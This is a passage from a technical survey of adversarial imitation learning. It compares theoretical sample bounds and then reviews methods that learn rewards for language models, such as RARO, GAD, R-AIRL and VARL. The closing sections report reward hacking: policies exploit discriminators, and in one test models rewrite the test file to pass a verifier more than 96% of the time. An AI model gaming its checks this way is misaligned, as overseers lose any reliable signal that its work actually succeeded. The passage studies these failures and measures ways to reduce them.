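On Hopper and Walker2d the two methods ended with similar returns, so their step counts can be compared directly, and MB-AIL needed roughly a third as many steps as OPT-AIL. On the humanoid, OPT-AIL reached only 34% of the expert's return. Its 220,000 steps were not enough to match the expert, so the ratio of 220,000 to 90,000 understates MB-AIL's advantage there. The humanoid in these tests has 45 inputs, compared with 376 in the version Tucker and colleagues described, so it may be an easier task than the one in older papers.

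Cloning did surprisingly badly with 64 demonstrations in MB-AIL's tests, reaching 58% of the expert's return on Walker2d. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison, it nearly equalled GAIL on that task with 25 complete trajectories. The cloned policy in MB-AIL's tests was a small network with 256 units per layer, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap.

The practical code differs from the analysed algorithm. It trains seven neural models instead of keeping every plausible one, runs the current policy in each, and trains SAC on the simulated trajectories with the highest estimated return, storing one from each round of simulation. In the theory, optimism means choosing the most favourable model that the data allow, whereas the code chooses the most favourable trajectory, which may come from a lucky sequence of random actions even if all seven models agree. The code also adds SAC's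 entropy bonus and a gradient penalty on the reward. Simulated steps don't count as environment steps, so the method saves environment steps but needs more computation.

### What pretraining saves

MB-AIL saves episodes by practising in a model. CoPT-AIL, as described earlier, saves them by taking both its first policy and its first reward from a cloned policy. Its theory gives the part of the gap that comes from a poor first reward:

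(1/K) · [(J(π_E, r*) − J(π₁, r*)) − (J(π_E, r₁) − J(π₁, r₁))]

where r* is the true reward and r₁ and π₁ are the initial reward and policy. If r₁ is a shaped version of r*, this error is zero.

Xu and colleagues call this error the main bottleneck, but their bound supports that only early in training. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expression is at most 2H/K, so after 100 updates it is at most 2% of the maximum return.

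With both initialized, and each step earning up to 1, the gap is at most of order

C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H²/N) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN))

where C is the coverage factor described earlier. In the first and third terms K and N appear as a product, so recording twice as many demonstrations allows half as many updates. The second term doesn't depend on K and sets a minimum number of demonstrations.

K has a different meaning here. It counts policy updates, because the analysed algorithm calculates the exact Q-function of every policy and the exact expected reward of the next one. The bound therefore omits the episodes needed to estimate those quantities. Xu and colleagues compare it with the regret bound of Shani and colleagues, which accounts for exploring unknown dynamics, so part of the apparent improvement comes from an easier setting. The practical version avoids exact calculations and used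 fewer environment steps in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't quantify that reduction.

### Regularization and the 1/K + 1/N bound

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a faster rate for stochastic experts. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, adds a penalty to each side of the game. The policy pays τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy. If the reference chooses uniformly at random, this is the familiar entropy bonus. The reward pays a quadratic penalty of strength α on both expert and learner data, much as in LS-IQ. With K episodes and N demonstrations, the regularized gap is at most of order

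1/K + 1/N

for fixed penalties and function classes of limited complexity. Both costs then grow only as 1/ε.

The speed-up comes from the curvature that the penalty adds to the adversary's objective. Suppose the adversary chooses a single number r between −1 and 1 to maximize gr, but knows the slope g only up to a sampling error e. If g is close to zero, the error can flip its sign, so the adversary picks the wrong endpoint and loses up to 2e. With a penalty, the adversary maximizes gr − αr²/2 instead. The best choice is then r = g/α, the error moves it by e/α, and the loss is e²/(2α). Sampling errors shrink as 1/√N, so this loss shrinks as 1/N.

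The policy side works the same way. The algorithm fits Q-functions to past data and adds an exploration bonus that reflects their uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler penalty makes the planning error proportional to the squared bonus divided by τ, rather than to the bonus itself. The sum of the squared bonuses grows only logarithmically with K, so their average falls as 1/K, up to a logarithmic factor.

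The bound is on the regularized gap, which is the total that the learner and the adversary could each still gain by changing strategy, with both penalties included. Foster and colleagues' 1/ε² lower bound for stochastic experts, and MB-AIL's for interactions, concern a different quantity, so there is no contradiction. The regularized gap can be zero while the learner differs from the expert. For the courier with α = τ = 1, equal weight on both data sets, a uniform reference and no discounting, the learner goes north 64% of the time at equilibrium, compared with 71% for the expert.

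Weaker penalties reduce this bias but slow down learning. At τ = 0.1 the learner settles at 70%, and the planning part of the episode bound becomes ten times as large. Bringing the ordinary gap down to ε would generally require shrinking both α and τ roughly in proportion to ε. Because the sample bounds contain factors of 1/(αε) and 1/(τε), they would then scale as 1/ε² again. Zhou and colleagues say that their rates don't carry over to the ordinary gap.

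The paper has no experiments. Its exploration bonus requires finding the two functions in the class that agree on past data and disagree most about a new action, which is hard with neural networks. Practical methods such as LS-IQ use similar penalties but lack the bonus, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out horizon factors, constants and logarithms of ε. "Ordinary" means the unregularized imitation gap.

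| Method | Main assumptions | Criterion | N | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | deterministic expert in the policy class | ordinary | log\|Π\|/ε | 0 |
| Log-loss cloning | stochastic expert in the policy class | ordinary | σ² log\|Π\|/ε² + log\|Π\|/ε | 0 |
| TV-AIL | finite states, deterministic expert, mistakes that lead to a bad absorbing state | ordinary, on average | \|S\|/ε² | no bound given |
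| Liu and colleagues' method | dynamics and rewards linear in d features | ordinary | d²/ε² | d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | true reward in the class, Q-class closed under Bellman updates, low eluder coefficient d | ordinary | log\|R\|/ε² | d log(\|Q\|\|R\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | true reward and dynamics in their classes | ordinary | σ_E² log\|R\|/ε² + log\|R\|/ε | [1 + σ²(d log\|P\| + log\|R\|)]/ε² + (d log\|P\| + log\|R\|)/ε |
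| CoPT-AIL | finite states and actions, exact policy evaluation, limited C | ordinary | \|S\|\|A\|/ε² | \|S\|\|A\|/(Nε²) + C\|S\|\|A\|/(Nε), counting updates |
| Dually Regularized AIL | convex reward class, Q-class closed under regularized Bellman updates, fixed α and τ | regularized | log\|R\|/ε | class complexity/ε |

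## Adversarially learned rewards for language models

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used adversarial imitation to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning has made these models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier can check the answers. Poems and financial analyses have no verifier, but there are plenty of good examples to imitate.

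### Text as a decision process

The policy is the language model. A state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token. A demonstration is a written answer, with or without the reasoning behind it.

These dynamics are known and never change, so a change in dynamics can't make a shaped reward misleading. Here, a reward "transfers" if it works for new questions or other models. Without discounting, shaping can't change how complete answers to a prompt rank, but it can move reward from one step to another, which matters for methods that average over tokens or look at the worst step. AIRL's theorem doesn't determine which steps the reward belongs to, because its linking condition fails. Each text has only one predecessor, so two texts are linked only if they differ in just their last token.

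Each environment step generates a token, which requires only computation and causes no wear on a robot. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) made two passes through 200,000 prompts, generating eight answers per prompt each time. At roughly 400 tokens per answer, that is over a billion steps, compared with GAIL's 25 million. Even so, training the largest model took only about 30 hours on 16 GPUs. Demonstrations are also far more numerous than the handful used for robots. If they come from a commercial model, each one requires a query, but *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that adversarial training can reuse stored answers, while asking the teacher to score every new attempt is expensive.

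The natural baseline is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to tokens. Because it uses the logarithmic loss, its errors need not grow with the length of the text, according to Foster and colleagues' analysis. Adversarial training must therefore offer some other benefit. It might help when the demonstrations omit the reasoning, when judging an answer is easier than writing one, or when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly.

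Most of the methods below update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy variant of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### Learning to reason from bare answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses demonstrations that contain only final answers to train models to reason. Fine-tuning can't teach reasoning that isn't in the data, and adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to an answer is infeasible. The paper's method, RARO, rewards the answer and lets the model find its own reasoning.

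The same language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and then answers it. As the critic, it is given the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, while the policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its probability of picking correctly is below 0.55. If the two answers become indistinguishable, the critic should declare a tie and every policy answer then receives 0.6, so this reward also becomes constant when imitation succeeds.

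The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to write an expression that makes 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human original.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
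| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | not applicable |

RARO came closest to matching training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an expression is much easier than finding one. It trailed by about nine points at both model sizes on DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the problem again.

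Fine-tuning was a weak baseline on DeepMath. The dataset includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them for every method, so fine-tuning trained the models to answer without reasoning. It made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse. A stronger baseline rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, and reached 49.3%. The demonstrations in this task are also nearly an answer key. If the policy's answer is identical to the expert's, the critic has no basis for distinguishing them and should output a tie. Poetry is therefore the better test of learning without a verifier, although its score depends on one model's judgments.

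The critic slowed each training step by 15% to 32%, and RARO needed more steps than training with a verifier because the critic first had to learn to give useful rewards.

### Imitating a chatbot

Ye and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student and gives each complete answer a single score D. It learns by minimizing

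−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The student's reward is the score itself. For a fixed student, the best score is the logarithm of how much more likely the teacher is than the student to write the answer, plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO subtracts that constant, so this method, called GAD, ends up with the same log-odds reward as AIRL, applied to whole answers. Such a reward favours answers the teacher would plausibly give over covering everything it might say, and the students in a small simulation behaved this way.

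GAD first fine-tunes the student and trains the discriminator during one pass through the data, then runs two adversarial passes. The baseline is fine-tuning alone on the same answers, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the dominant approach when only the teacher's text is available. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the 14-billion-parameter student and the average answer length in tokens. The training prompts come from LMSYS-Chat, and Dolly is a different set of instructions.

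| | LMSYS-Chat score | Length | Dolly score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |

GAD scored higher than fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets, and human judges preferred it in most comparisons. But fine-tuning imitated the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, more closely. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD's answers were a third longer than the teacher's, while fine-tuning matched the teacher's length and more of its phrases. A perfect copy would score the same as GPT-5-Chat, so the student's higher score must come from something other than resemblance. Length may explain part of it, if GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its GPT-4o score, which favours methods whose scores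 fluctuate.

Without training the discriminator before adversarial training began, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on LMSYS-Chat, no better than fine-tuning at 49.2. The full method scored 50.8. Using a larger discriminator didn't improve the results.

### Sorting solutions by their final answer

A discriminator that separates expert text from model text may learn style and ignore whether the reasoning is right. To avoid this, R-AIRL, the method of *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, labels as positive the expert's solutions and any solution by the policy that reaches the same final answer. It labels as negative the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. A classifier scores individual tokens, and the reward is the average of its log-odds. Unlike AIRL, R-AIRL has no log π term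 or shaping term.

The new labels, which depended on the final answer instead of showing only who wrote the solution, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31% to 56%. This is strong evidence that plain adversarial imitation learned the wrong features here. The new labels also weaken the claim that R-AIRL needs no verifier, since comparing final answers with a known answer is how one would normally check such problems.

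This time the baseline was fine-tuning on the same worked solutions. The "sparse" version of R-AIRL scores only the last token, and the "dense" version scores every token. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields) and MedReason (medical exam questions).

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
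| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

Across three models and three datasets, sparse R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, though several margins were within statistical error. Simply rewarding correct answers did better in all nine. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so R-AIRL could lead partly because fine-tuning made a model worse, as it did on DeepMath.

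Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, go further and use no expert in their main experiments. They check the model's own solutions and keep the correct ones as the reference data. AIRL's discriminator then compares individual reasoning steps with those of the current policy. If the references come from that same policy, Bayes' rule gives the best log-odds reward for a partial solution:

log [P(correct | steps so far) / P(correct | question)]

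Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time. A step that raises its chance to 80% brings the reward to log 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers it to 10% brings the reward to −1.39. The discriminator now predicts success, and its reward is constant only when the model always succeeds or always fails. This reward doesn't reveal an expert's aims, but it is well suited to guiding a search through possible solutions.

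Jin and colleagues trained with the discriminator's reward and a direct reward for correct answers, weighted equally. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.2% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 76.6% using only the direct reward and 79.4% using only the discriminator's.

### Using the reward after training

The easiest way to reuse a learned reward is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. RARO's critic can pick the best of 16 answers through a knockout tournament with four votes per match. This raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown and from 57.5% to 68.4% on DeepMath with the largest model. It did not help that model with poetry, the only task without a verifier, where the win rate stayed at 25.0%.

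Picking the best of 16 solutions by R-AIRL's reward beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The dense model that had done badly on GSM8K gained the most, 17.4 points, but still scored below fine-tuning. Rewards trained with other models or on other datasets also helped to rank a fine-tuned model's solutions. However, a random pick is an easy baseline to beat, and taking the most common answer caught up with picking by reward as the number of solutions grew. Weighting those votes by the reward worked best overall.

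The reward from *AIRL-S* also worked for a model it was not trained with. Using it to pick from 64 solutions raised a weaker, Mistral-based model from 28.6% to 46.6% on MATH500, compared with 44.2% for the best of three existing reward models. On the smaller AMC test, the lead was 1.1 points, or one question out of 83.

Token-level rewards might also show where a solution goes wrong. R-AIRL tested this by inserting single errors into correct GSM8K solutions and looking for the sharpest fall in the dense reward. With a Llama model, the fall was within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But the inserted errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, much like those the classifier had seen in training, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

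Training another model on a finished reward is a harder test, because the new model can learn to exploit the reward's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues came closest to this test. They fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator against it, froze the discriminator and then trained the student on the discriminator's scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator had been trained against only one version of the student. A discriminator from a full adversarial run might be harder to exploit, but none of these papers trained a new model on such a reward.

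### How policies exploited the discriminator

RARO's policy exploited the critic even though the critic kept learning. In runs without a replay buffer, the policy rotated through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic had forgotten them. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled everything a tie. To remedy this, RARO draws half of the critic's examples from all past answers, which raised DeepMath accuracy for the smallest model from 35.4% to 41.3%. Old data helped the discriminator, as it did with robots, but rewards still oscillated during the poetry training.

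In the stable runs, many wrong answers probably earned the tie reward. The critic settled on a tie for about 70% of pairs, but the finished model solved only 41% of the test problems.

In R-AIRL, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not, mostly when the reward scored every token. Limiting extreme rewards made little difference in a separate test. Scoring only the last token was more reliable, but it loses the detail needed to locate errors.

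Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found that a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on length, so the length of the model's stories swung during training. Training became steadier when they gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also restricts the discriminator to features the designer chooses, and keeps refitting it to recent answers when the reward is used for training.

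Damani and colleagues also don't use the discriminator to judge correctness. Their method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's estimate D by a verifier's result, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. When they trained a model to fix bugs in programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits as small as those of human programmers. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small edits but its accuracy did not improve. RARO's critic did improve accuracy, perhaps because it reasons before deciding and sees the expert's answer alongside the policy's. Without that reasoning, the critic declared only ties, and RARO did no better than fine-tuning.

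In another test, the model could pass the verifier by rewriting the test file. Models that were fine-tuned and then trained with the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while real accuracy went from 20% to 60%. Presumably, once cheating became common, the discriminator could use it to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations, and stopped rewarding it. This protection depends on the demonstrations, only a tenth of which contained cheating. If most had, the discriminator would have had no basis for discouraging it.
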